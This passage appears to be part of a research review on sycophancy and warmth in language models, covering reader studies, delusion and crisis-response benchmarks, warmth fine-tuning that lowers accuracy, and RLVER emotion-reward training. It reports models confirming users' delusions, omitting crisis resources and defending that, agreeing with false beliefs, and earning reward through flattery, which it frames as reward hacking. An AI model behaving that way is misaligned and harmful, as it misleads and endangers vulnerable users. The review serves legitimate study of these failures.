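Lay readers notice excessive validation when it is blatant. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people AI replies to conflicts at work or in private life. The replies came in five versions, from critical, through neutral and mildly supportive, to gushing. Readers rated the replies as more sycophantic as validation increased, with an especially large jump between mild support and openly taking the user's side. Their trust in the AI and their opinion of its competence peaked at the neutral or mildly supportive level, then fell.

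The two studies are compatible. Yu and Rau's most sycophantic replies glorified the user, which is easy to spot, while GPT-5.6's friend replies mostly agreed in a measured tone. Still, in conflicts about personal relationships, readers found Yu and Rau's most sycophantic replies warmer than the next most sycophantic ones.

### Why perceived empathy and sycophancy go together

Endorse was nearly unrelated to comfort in the text of replies, but readers' impressions of empathy and sycophancy do tend to go together. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed an eight-item questionnaire for conversations that have no correct answer to check against. It has three parts:

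- Uncritical agreement: supporting the user's viewpoint without disagreeing or questioning assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with the user.

In two studies with 586 participants in total, each person read a conversation with a chatbot that had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. Perceived empathy had a correlation of 0.32 with overall sycophancy in the first study and 0.24 in the second. The parts behaved quite differently:

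| Part of the scale | Correlation with perceived empathy, first study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Excitement | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Readers who thought a chatbot was trying to ingratiate itself did not find it more empathic, and they trusted it less. Perceived empathy is most strongly linked to excitement about the conversation, but that is hardly a fault by itself, and a chatbot could show it while disagreeing with everything the user said. Uncritical agreement is more troubling, because readers seem to credit a chatbot with empathy when it never questions the user.

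This result probably conflicts less with the correlation of 0.04 than it seems to. *What Users Cannot See* had judges look for specific behaviours in the text, whereas Rehani and colleagues asked each reader for overall impressions of both qualities. A reader who liked the chatbot may have rated it generously on several questions. The chatbots instructed to challenge people may also have come across as cold. A reply that questioned the graduate's claim while acknowledging her hurt might have seemed just as empathic as one that agreed.

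Rehani and colleagues suggest that the warmth people want from AI may be what makes it sycophantic. Establishing this requires making a model warmer and then measuring whether it agrees more, because a correlation between impressions can't show that one causes the other.

### When agreeing is right

A lower Endorse score isn't always better. If an employer refuses to pay someone for a month's work, "That was wrong" is a fair response, and speculating about the employer's good intentions would be insulting. That reply still scores a 2 for moral concordance under the rubric, because judges are instructed to describe what a reply does, not whether it suits the situation. *What Users Cannot See* accepts that moral agreement can help someone who has been treated unfairly, and that tentative agreement can build rapport. The paper's concern is with replies that treat an uncertain interpretation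 as settled or go further than the user did.

Claims about why someone acted are harder to justify than judgements about what they did. The graduate knows that her sister wasn't there, and may know that her sister had promised to come. If so, a model could reasonably reply, "It was unfair to promise and then not turn up." The graduate is much less likely to know whether her sister "did it because she doesn't care", and the model has even less information, because it has only her account. The friend prompt increased endorsement of claims about motives the most.

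A developer could check each draft reply for strong endorsement and add another perspective where the evidence is weak. The researchers propose a similar method but have not tested whether it works or whether users would still feel supported. Adding another perspective to every reply could lead the model to make excuses for people who have behaved badly.

### Accepting the premises of a delusion

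Delusions are a clearer case, because agreement can do serious harm even when the distress is real. Clinicians who treat psychosis aim for "non-collusive" empathy, which means acknowledging how frightening an experience is without confirming the belief behind it. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots can do the same over a 16-turn conversation.

The study used 30 fictional users, written with the help of a language model and based on 40 reported cases in which a chatbot had reinforced someone's delusion. Another model played each user in two versions. Both became distressed on the same schedule and eventually mentioned harming themselves or others, but only one held a delusion, such as believing that the chatbot was sentient or that they had received a spiritual revelation. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the delusion reasonably well,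 although the conversations could diverge as the simulated user reacted to the chatbot's replies.

Aquilina and colleagues call a reply unsafe empathy when it validates the user's emotions while also confirming a delusion or enabling harm. In four openly available models, 73% to 81% of the emotionally validating replies to delusional users were unsafe, compared with 28% to 38% when the user was only distressed. All the models except Llama-3.3-70B were also less reliable at directing delusional users to help. During the most dangerous phase, the small model OLMo-3-7B directed users to help in 37.2% of its replies when they were only distressed, and in 8.3% when they were also delusional.

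The larger commercial systems, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, while Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% and the smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The two commercial systems also intervened more often when the user was delusional. So supportive conversation doesn't have to involve unsafe empathy.

Aquilina and colleagues then looked at which habits were associated with a failure to intervene. Long runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer interventions whether or not the user was delusional. Long runs of accepting the user's premises were associated with slightly more intervention for users who were only distressed (a correlation of 0.26) but much less for delusional users (−0.44). Accepting the premises might therefore help explain why delusional conversations go so much worse, while emotional validation doesn't. Once a model has agreed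 for ten turns that the user is a messenger of God, telling that user to see a doctor would contradict what it has already said.

That explanation, which Aquilina and colleagues call "narrative debt", is still a hypothesis. A model that can't recognise delusions would both accept the premises and fail to intervene, without one causing the other. This may be part of the problem for OLMo, which missed 80% of delusional messages when asked to look for them. Poor recognition explains Qwen3-30B's behaviour less well, because that model identified delusions fairly accurately when asked. Without such a prompt, it still intervened at least once during the dangerous phase in only 11% of delusional conversations, compared with 37% of the others.

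Asking the four open models to assess the user's distress before replying did not make them less likely to confirm delusions. They nearly always recognised the distress anyway. Asking them to look for a delusion and then write themselves advice on how to respond did help, but they still directed delusional users to help less often than other users.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

A reply can also be comforting and avoid endorsing anything harmful, yet leave out help that the person needs. The TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The research it covers is almost certainly *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month with the same finding.

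For this test, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. A language model drafted criteria for a good reply to each conversation, which the clinicians and counsellors revised and added to. Three LLM judges then checked replies from 25 models against those criteria. In 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources.

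Missing a criterion is less alarming than the headline implies. A criterion might call for a particular crisis service, so a reply that named a different one could miss it. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed criterion and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, though 12.5% offered it only earlier in the conversation and not in the final reply.

The models were generally better at being kind than at calming a crisis. The median model met 85.2% of the criteria for compassion but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation, where the best model reached 74.6%. Longer replies tended to score higher because they have more room to satisfy criteria, and a high score is only weakly related to clinicians' overall judgement of a reply. Models also seem to apply a different standard from the clinicians, which better recognition of distress would not fix. When Rein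 and colleagues showed models a reply that included something their own had left out, the models usually still preferred their own. When the missing element was resources, they explicitly defended the omission in 39.4% of their explanations.

Models seem to be improving. Transluce, an AI research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI systems. It reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with less clear-cut requests, such as role-play or creative writing about suicide.

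Long conversations may be harder still. Rein and colleagues also asked trained testers to try to provoke failures in one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, over conversations of about 40 exchanges. The testers succeeded in 18 of 20 conversations. The most common failure was sycophancy, which they recorded in 15 conversations, and in 10 the model encouraged emotional dependence. Ordinary users don't set out to make a model fail, so these figures are weak evidence of how often it happens in normal use. But they do suggest that a model whose first reply comforts without endorsing may not keep doing so throughout a long conversation.

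## Fine-tuning for warmth and its cost in accuracy

To test whether making a model warmer also makes it less truthful, researchers have to change only its warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tried to do this with five models. The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed with more false beliefs. But the average effect was smaller than readers might infer from the study's headline figures, and other researchers dispute how much of it comes from warmth.

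### Making the models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, the usual name for fine-tuning on example replies. The model reads a prompt x and predicts the example reply y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the example. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the example's exact wording. The loss doesn't depend on whether the reply is true, so a model can learn any pattern the examples share, including patterns its developers haven't noticed.

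The examples came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers sampled 1,617 of them, split evenly among six categories such as factual questions, advice and refusals, so that the models would not become warm on only one kind of request or stop refusing requests they should refuse. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies to sound like a close and supportive friend, with instructions to preserve every fact. The researchers trained Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

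They scored warmth with SocioT Warmth, which uses GPT-2, an old and small language model, to estimate how likely a reply is after words such as "My friend said" compared with words such as "The stranger said":

warmth = log P(reply | close relationship) − log P(reply | distant relationship)

This score measures how intimate the language is, which is not the same as empathy. When *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* tested the score on pairs of replies, it matched people's judgement of which reply was more empathic in only 31% of comparisons, while GPT-4o's choice matched theirs in 78%. However, Ibrahim and colleagues also asked people to rate the trained models' replies, and the raters found them warmer.

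Warmth rose sharply during the first two epochs (complete passes through the training examples) and then levelled off. Training for longer risks overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its examples and performs worse on anything else. The researchers therefore compared each original model with its version after epoch 2.

### More errors, especially with sad users

Each model answered open-ended questions from four sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories and other disinformation). GPT-4o marked the answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting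 for differences between models and tasks.

Some of the errors were serious. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small answered that many people believe he escaped, and cited declassified documents as evidence.

The researchers then added a personal remark to each question. When the user expressed sadness, as in "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points.

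When the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. Most of that gap reflects a general loss of accuracy, because the warm models also made more mistakes when the user stated no belief. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of the same study, reports a gap of 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one. So about 3.4 points of the gap come from the warm models being more susceptible to the user's mistake.

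This table shows how many points warmth training added to each model's error rate in the preprint, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Question alone | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

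All five models got worse. Sadness greatly widened the gap in three of them and narrowed it in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The *Nature* abstract reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but this range describes the worse cases, and the average was 7.43. The researchers tested each of the five models under 18 conditions, with and without personal remarks and false beliefs. In the preprint's figures, the increase reached 10 points in about a third of those 90 combinations, and nearly all of these involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The largest increase was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B with a sad and mistaken user. For GPT-4o, the only commercial model of the five, the increase stayed below 10 points in every condition.

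In the press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate" and 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. The 40% is a relative increase, since the average error rate rose from 23.5% to 32.1%, or 37% more errors, when users stated a false belief and added no personal remark.

A developer considering fine-tuning a model for warmth should probably expect it to lose between 0 and 15 points of accuracy on ordinary questions, depending on the model. That is still a lot for a change meant to affect only tone.

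### What the controls rule out

Warmth training might have damaged the models in some way that has little to do with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks.

They first tested general ability and safety. Scores barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, or on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A general loss of knowledge or safeguards therefore probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, at least for the four larger models. But multiple-choice questions leave no room for a tactful or evasive answer, so a model that picks the right option on a test might still fail to give the right answer in conversation.

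The shorter length of warm replies explains very little of the drop in accuracy. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original replies, and shorter replies were slightly more likely to be wrong. But adjusting for length reduced the average drop only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most important check was "cold" fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to be concise, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Training on these conversations therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

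Warmth may not account for the whole difference. The instructions for cold replies asked for clear and efficient information, which could itself improve accuracy and hide some of the damage done by the training data. Llama-70B's accuracy did rise by 4 to 8 points after cold training. A better comparison would also have included models trained on the same replies with their tone unchanged. The researchers made no cold version of Mistral-Small, the model that lost the most accuracy on questions without additions.

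The last check used a warm prompt instead of training, so forgetting couldn't explain any loss of accuracy. In the preprint, the prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 points on questions alone and by 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. It raised Llama-70B's accuracy by 4.4 points on questions alone, but lowered it by 3.7 when the user was both sad and mistaken. Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy without any training, but it doesn't always do so.

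### Did the rewriting change more than tone?

GPT-4o may have changed some facts when it rewrote the replies. The researchers compared 50 warm replies with the originals. Even if none of those 50 changed a fact, up to about 6% of the full set, or roughly 200 replies, could have done so.

The cold models kept their accuracy, which is some evidence that the warm models did not lose theirs because of factual errors introduced by the warm rewriting. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm replies, not by rewriting ChatGPT's originals. If the warm rewriting had introduced wrong dates or drug names, the cold models would have learned many of the same mistakes.

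A subtler change could have escaped this check. For example, the warm version might have changed ChatGPT's "No, that's a myth" to "I can see why you'd believe that, and lots of people do!" The cold instructions told GPT-4o to remove reassurance and validation, so the cold version might lose the undue agreement along with the friendliness. The warm models would then be learning to avoid contradicting people, even though the warm instructions asked only to validate feelings, not to endorse beliefs.

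Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warmth and inaccuracy go together in human writing, because people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. If so, a model that learns one may also learn the other. Whether this inaccuracy is a flaw in the data or a part of warmth depends partly on how one defines warmth.

The LessWrong forum post *emergent sycophancy* describes a smaller experiment that did include replies with an unaltered tone. Its author trained warm, cold and unaltered versions of GPT-4o on 2,500 ShareGPT questions with newly generated answers, plus 250 refusals of harmful requests. Each version then talked with a simulated user who became increasingly delusional. The warm version went along with the delusions more than the unaltered version, and the cold version did so less. This supports a role for warmth itself, but the experiment used only nine conversation scripts, and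 the author read the transcripts and found the warm and unaltered versions more alike than different.

The same author had trouble reproducing the original result on false beliefs. When the simulated user asserted a wrong answer, about as many of the model's answers got better as got worse. The author also doubted some of the marking. TruthfulQA asks what happens if you open an umbrella indoors, and a model could be marked wrong for answering that people tend to call it bad luck without mentioning that the umbrella might knock something over. The author did not have the original code or data, so these problems could come from the replication.

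One version in this experiment learned to open with a compliment and then give an unchanged answer, and it showed only small signs of becoming more sycophantic. Prompting GPT-4o to add compliments had a stronger effect, because the compliment could then influence the rest of the reply. This suggests one way warmth might lead to error. A model predicts each word from the words before it, so an opening such as "You're so in tune with this" makes agreement a more natural continuation.

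### The case that the data is to blame

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* argues that Ibrahim and colleagues blamed warmth for a loss of accuracy caused mostly by the training data. That data, ShareGPT, consists of long, mixed conversations, while the tests use short factual questions. Training on one kind of text can make a model worse at another, regardless of the text's tone.

To test this, the researchers built a larger ShareGPT set of 15,870 conversations and trained three small models on it. One version of the data kept ChatGPT's original replies, and another made them warm. The table shows the change in score, in points, from the untrained model. The factual columns average the scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. The honesty columns are based on how often a model under pressure avoided contradicting the beliefs it otherwise stated.

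| Model | Factual, original replies | Factual, warm replies | Honesty, original replies | Honesty, warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | −16 | −8 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | +32 | +34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −9.0 | −5.3 | −26 | −11 |

The models lost about 6 points on average on the factual tests, whether they were trained on the warm replies or on ChatGPT's own, so the data seems to be the main problem for these models. The honesty scores are harder to interpret because they come from only 125 questions and change by as much as 34 points in opposite directions.

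This is a good reason to include an unaltered control in future experiments, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. The two studies share only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and in the earlier study warmth training hardly affected that model's answers to questions without additions. The larger models, which lost accuracy more clearly after warmth training, did well after cold training on the same kind of data. The tests also differed. The newer study used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and Ibrahim and colleagues generally found no loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions either. Their open-ended questions give a warm model more opportunity to be vague or agreeable.

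The control is also imperfect. ChatGPT wrote the original replies, but GPT-4o rewrote the warm ones and may have improved them in the process. An experiment could settle the matter by training the larger models on unaltered, warm and cold replies from the same writer, then asking them open-ended questions.

### Matching the tone to the task

If mismatched data causes much of the damage, better-matched data should reduce it. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* tested this with 4,803 examples closer to the evaluation tasks. A uniformly warm version used friendly replies throughout, while an adaptive version used direct replies to maths, logic and legal questions, firm corrections of mistaken users, professional replies to medical and safety questions, and warm replies only for emotional support.

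Uniform warmth now lowered the three models' scores on the factual tests by an average of no more than 1 point. Some of this improvement may have come from the training data, which included questions from the same source as MedQA. But the data did not include TriviaQA or TruthfulQA, and performance on those held up too.

Honesty, however, fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three uniformly warm models. The adaptive versions did better: honesty fell by 8, rose by 20 and fell by 6. So even when warm training leaves a model's factual knowledge unchanged, it may make the model more likely to produce statements that contradict its beliefs. There was no version with an unaltered tone this time, so it isn't certain how much of the fall came from warmth.

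The safer data also produced less empathy. On a five-point scale for replies to mental-health questions, uniformly warm ShareGPT training had raised Llama's score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. With the matched data, the gains were only 0.14 and 0.09, and Qwen's score fell by 0.39. The models may have lost less accuracy partly because they didn't become much warmer.

Prompts that ask for warmth only when it is needed have a similar problem. A prompt for constant warmth reduced GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%, partly because exact-match scoring penalised rephrased answers. With a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional subjects, the model scored 74.6%. But that prompt also included an instruction not to add unnecessary warmth, and the model's empathy score on mental-health questions fell from 3.67 to 3.35, below its score with no warmth instruction.

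### Warm replies to disagreeable users

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) looked at a different risk, that a warm model will help with harmful requests. They suspected that ordinary warm conversations teach models to link warmth with compliance, because the user rarely gives the assistant a reason to be kind and firm at the same time.

As a remedy, Cheung and Yang used GPT-4o to rewrite the user's side of about 3,000 ShareGPT exchanges to be blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure, and then to rewrite the assistant's replies to be warm and calming. The new exchanges contained no added harmful requests and no safety labels. They compared this "paired" data with ordinary warm rewriting and with a version that changed only the user's side, then gave each model 300 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage each model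 complied with.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary warmth | Disagreeable user only | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 56.3 | 22.3 | 27.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 36.0 | 32.3 | 26.7 |

Ordinary warmth training made only two of the four models, SmolLM3 and Qwen, less safe. The paired data avoided about two-thirds of the increase in compliance for SmolLM3 and nearly nine-tenths for Qwen, but neither improvement met the study's threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In Llama and Mistral, which had not become less safe, the paired data reduced compliance further.

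Changing only the user's side produced the safest version of three of the four models, but it made two of the four less warm than before training. The paired versions all became warmer, but those of Llama and Mistral gained only about half as much warmth as with ordinary warmth training, which might explain some of their extra safety.

The scoring was also crude. A reply counted as compliance if it contained none of about 30 phrases associated with refusal, such as "I cannot". When asked for the best way to torture someone, one paired model replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant and would be happy to help if they said more. This reply gave no instructions for torture, but it wasn't a firm refusal either.

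These results seem to conflict with those of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose warm models refused harmful requests as often as the originals did. The intensity of training may explain the difference. Cheung and Yang used smaller models and a learning rate 20 times higher than Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, so each training step could change the model much more. Cheung and Yang did not test sycophancy or open-ended factual accuracy, so it is unknown whether training examples with disagreeable users would reduce the sycophancy and factual errors found in the earlier study. The approach is still promising, because it gives a model examples of being kind to someone without giving in to them.

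### Prompting current models for both

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used prompts and no fine-tuning, so the study does not replicate the warmth experiment, but it does show whether current models can be both accurate and kind. A simulated user pressured each model over five exchanges. An LLM judge gave separate scores for sycophancy and coldness, where coldness meant ignoring or distorting what the user had shared, or overriding their choices.

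With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy, and most were rarely cold. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced Gemini's sycophancy from 64.4% to 7.4% but raised its coldness from 5.5% to 41.8%. The same prompt reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy from 27.4% to 3.1% and raised its coldness from 0.9% to 15.5%.

A third prompt instructed the models to be firm about facts and to acknowledge the user's feelings. It reduced sycophancy to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither became colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned this prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. All four models they tried it on were also more sycophantic with it than with the accuracy prompt, so adding the instruction about feelings still made them less firm.

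## Reinforcement learning from a simulated user's mood

Fine-tuning on example replies teaches a model to imitate them, regardless of how they would affect a reader. Reinforcement learning can reward the effect instead. *RLVER* ("reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards"; Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) had a small model talk with simulated users and rewarded it for leaving them in a better mood. The model's score rose about sixfold. But another model assigns that score, and a later experiment found that this kind of training can make a model more likely to tell people who did something wrong that they didn't.

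### A user with a hidden wish

The simulated users come from SAGE, a testing framework that Zhang, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025). A language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, plays each user from a script with four parts. A script for the graduate might look like this:

- Persona: 22, impatient, blunt when upset.
- Background: what happened at the ceremony, earlier quarrels with her sister, and which kinds of reply would raise or lower her mood.
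- Goal: to have a heart-to-heart talk.
- Hidden intention: to hear that none of this is her fault. She may hint at it but not say it.

After each reply, the simulator answers a fixed list of questions about what the reply is meant to convey, whether it serves the hidden intention, and what the character would think and feel. It then picks a number from −10 to +10 and adds it to a running emotion score between 0 and 100. A second prompt writes the user's next message to suit the new mood. A user who reaches 100 says thanks and goodbye, and one whose score falls very low breaks off the conversation. Otherwise the conversation ends after at most ten exchanges. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

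The hidden intention largely determines which replies do well. For example, asking "Has she told you why she wasn't there?" could annoy a graduate who wants to hear that she is blameless, but please one who wants to understand her sister. Wang and colleagues spread their 500 training scenarios fairly evenly over eight intentions. In 66 scenarios the user wants agreement that they are not at fault, and in 57 they want sincere praise for something they did. In the rest, users want things like advice, a listener, or a critical look at what went wrong.

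### From a mood score to a training signal

The model gets one score for a whole conversation, and that score means little without a comparison, since 60 is good with a furious user and poor with a cheerful one. Both algorithms that Wang and colleagues tried therefore calculate an advantage, which is how much better a conversation went than expected. They make the words in conversations with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely, and they limit how much one update can change these probabilities.

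The algorithms differ in where the expectation comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model hold several conversations from the same starting point, four in this case, and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four conversations with the graduate end at 20, 40, 60 and 80. The rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.224. The advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

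Final scores of 60, 62, 64 and 66 would give the same advantages, so GRPO can update the model as much for a trivial difference in the simulator's scores as for a large one. GRPO also gives every reply in a conversation the same advantage, including a clumsy reply in a conversation that ended well.

### What the training changed

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each algorithm, with and without written reasoning before every reply. The Sentient Benchmark is the average final emotion score over 100 new scenarios of the same kind. The chat test uses simulated users who mostly want everyday conversation.

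| Training | Written reasoning | Sentient Benchmark | Chat | Maths (MATH-500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 |
| PPO | No | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| PPO | Yes | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 |
| GRPO | No | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 |
| GRPO | Yes | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 |

The best version, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved its score from 13.3 to 79.2, about level with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o (79.9). In ordinary chat it gained only 24 points, reaching 62.1, well behind GPT-4o's 80.9. So much of what it learned seems specific to emotional support, or to this benchmark.

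Maths scores fell by 0.4 to 2.6 points and coding scores rose. These results suggest that the model largely kept its general ability, but the warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues showed that such results don't guarantee accuracy in open-ended answers.

Written reasoning helped a lot with PPO and a little with GRPO. Without it, models tended to settle on safe phrases such as "You're not alone". An LLM judge rated the PPO model with reasoning higher on empathic depth and insight but lower on practical solutions than the PPO model without it. However, only the prompt without reasoning tells the model to keep replies brief and casual, which probably limited their depth.

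### How verifiable is the score?

In mathematics, a reward is verifiable when a program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues call their emotion score verifiable because each change follows from written reasoning about the user's script. Anyone can read that reasoning and judge whether it fits, which most learned reward models don't allow. But there is no correct answer to check the score against. It is a judgment by DeepSeek-V3, which by default simulates the users in both training and testing.

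The evidence for SAGE has a similar problem. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that emotion scores correlate at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of helping relationships. But DeepSeek-V3, rather than a person, filled in the questionnaire after reading the inner thoughts it had written for the simulated user.

A comparison with human judgments is more convincing. Four annotators saw the same information as the simulator in 100 conversations and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. The simulator agreed with them 85.3% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (78.5%). Its mood changes are therefore sensible given its scripts, but a language model also wrote those scripts, and real users might react differently.

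Results depend partly on which model simulates the user. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models with two simulators, and both simulators favoured their own models. Qwen3-Max ranked third when Qwen3-Max played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. With such cases removed, the two rankings were very similar. Rankings are therefore fairly robust, but a model trained and tested on the same simulator will probably look better than it is.

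This seems to have happened with RLVER. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested an RLVER model on the Sentient Benchmark with three newer judges. It scored about 47, 53 and 65, compared with 9, 8 and 32 for the untrained model. These gains of 33 to 46 points are large, but smaller than the 66-point gain Wang and colleagues reported. On EQ-Bench 3, a separate test of emotional intelligence, RLVER training made almost no difference with any of the three judges. Huang and colleagues used RLVER as a baseline for their own method, so they had no particular reason to find its best settings.

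It is also unclear whether the model got better at understanding people. In *Can You Break RLVER?*, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) simulated users who escalate, gaslight or demand unconditional validation. Training clearly improved these users' moods. The PPO model with reasoning finished with an average score of 0.963 out of 1, against 0.761 for the untrained model. But it did no better than the untrained model on a measure of how well a model tracks the user's emotional state. S K and colleagues caution that this measure covers only what shows in the conversation, not what the model internally represents.

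### Flattery as a route to a high score

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts sycophancy as a major form of it, because a model that earns reward by agreeing learns to agree even when the user is wrong.

RLVER does little to prevent this. Its prompt gives the model the goal "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". The agreeing reply could improve the friend's mood, and the clinging reply ("I always am") could make the relationship closer. The reward penalizes a false statement, or making a user dependent, only if the simulated user minds.

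Wang and colleagues offer three defences. They use explicit reasoning in place of an opaque reward model, they vary what users want, and they show that high scores did not come from writing longer replies. The last point rules out padding but not flattery, which can be short. Varying the users is a better defence, since someone who wants a critical analysis shouldn't reward a model for praise. But the standard simulator sometimes responds well to general encouragement even when the reply misses the hidden intention. Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulator that doesn't, but models trained on it did worse, even when tested on it. They suggest that a user who is hard to please gives a weak model too little to learn from.

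In their count of what the replies did, praise and "deep empathy" became much more common during training, while advice and problem analysis stayed rare. They interpret this as a move towards genuine empathy, but their category of deep empathy includes telling users that the model shares their view, which could instead be endorsement.

One of their sample conversations shows how the two can be hard to tell apart. A user complains that colleagues disliked an idea he raised in a meeting and that his boss said it lacked depth. He wants sincere praise and support but doesn't say so. The trained model tells him that he "stayed true to your professional judgment" and calls what he did leadership, without ever asking what the idea was. Some of this is fair, since speaking up can take courage, but nothing in the conversation establishes whether his judgment was good.

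### Training on users who want validation

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated users who privately want validation make a model more sycophantic. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in RLVER's environment and varied only the share of these users, from none to 50%. RLVER's own share is 24.6%, which matches the combined share of users who want to be told they are not at fault and users who want praise.

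They then gave each model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as endorsement only if it said the poster was not in the wrong and did not mention any fault on their part.

The untrained model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. After training without validation-seekers, the rate was 34% to 36%, and each 10-percentage-point increase in their share of the simulated users added 3 to 4 points. The increase in sycophancy therefore depended on the presence of validation-seekers, and rewarding a simulated user's mood did not by itself make this model more sycophantic.

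The trained models could still tell who was at fault. Zhang, Xie and colleagues measured this with signal-detection theory, which separates how well a judge distinguishes two groups from how readily the judge says yes:

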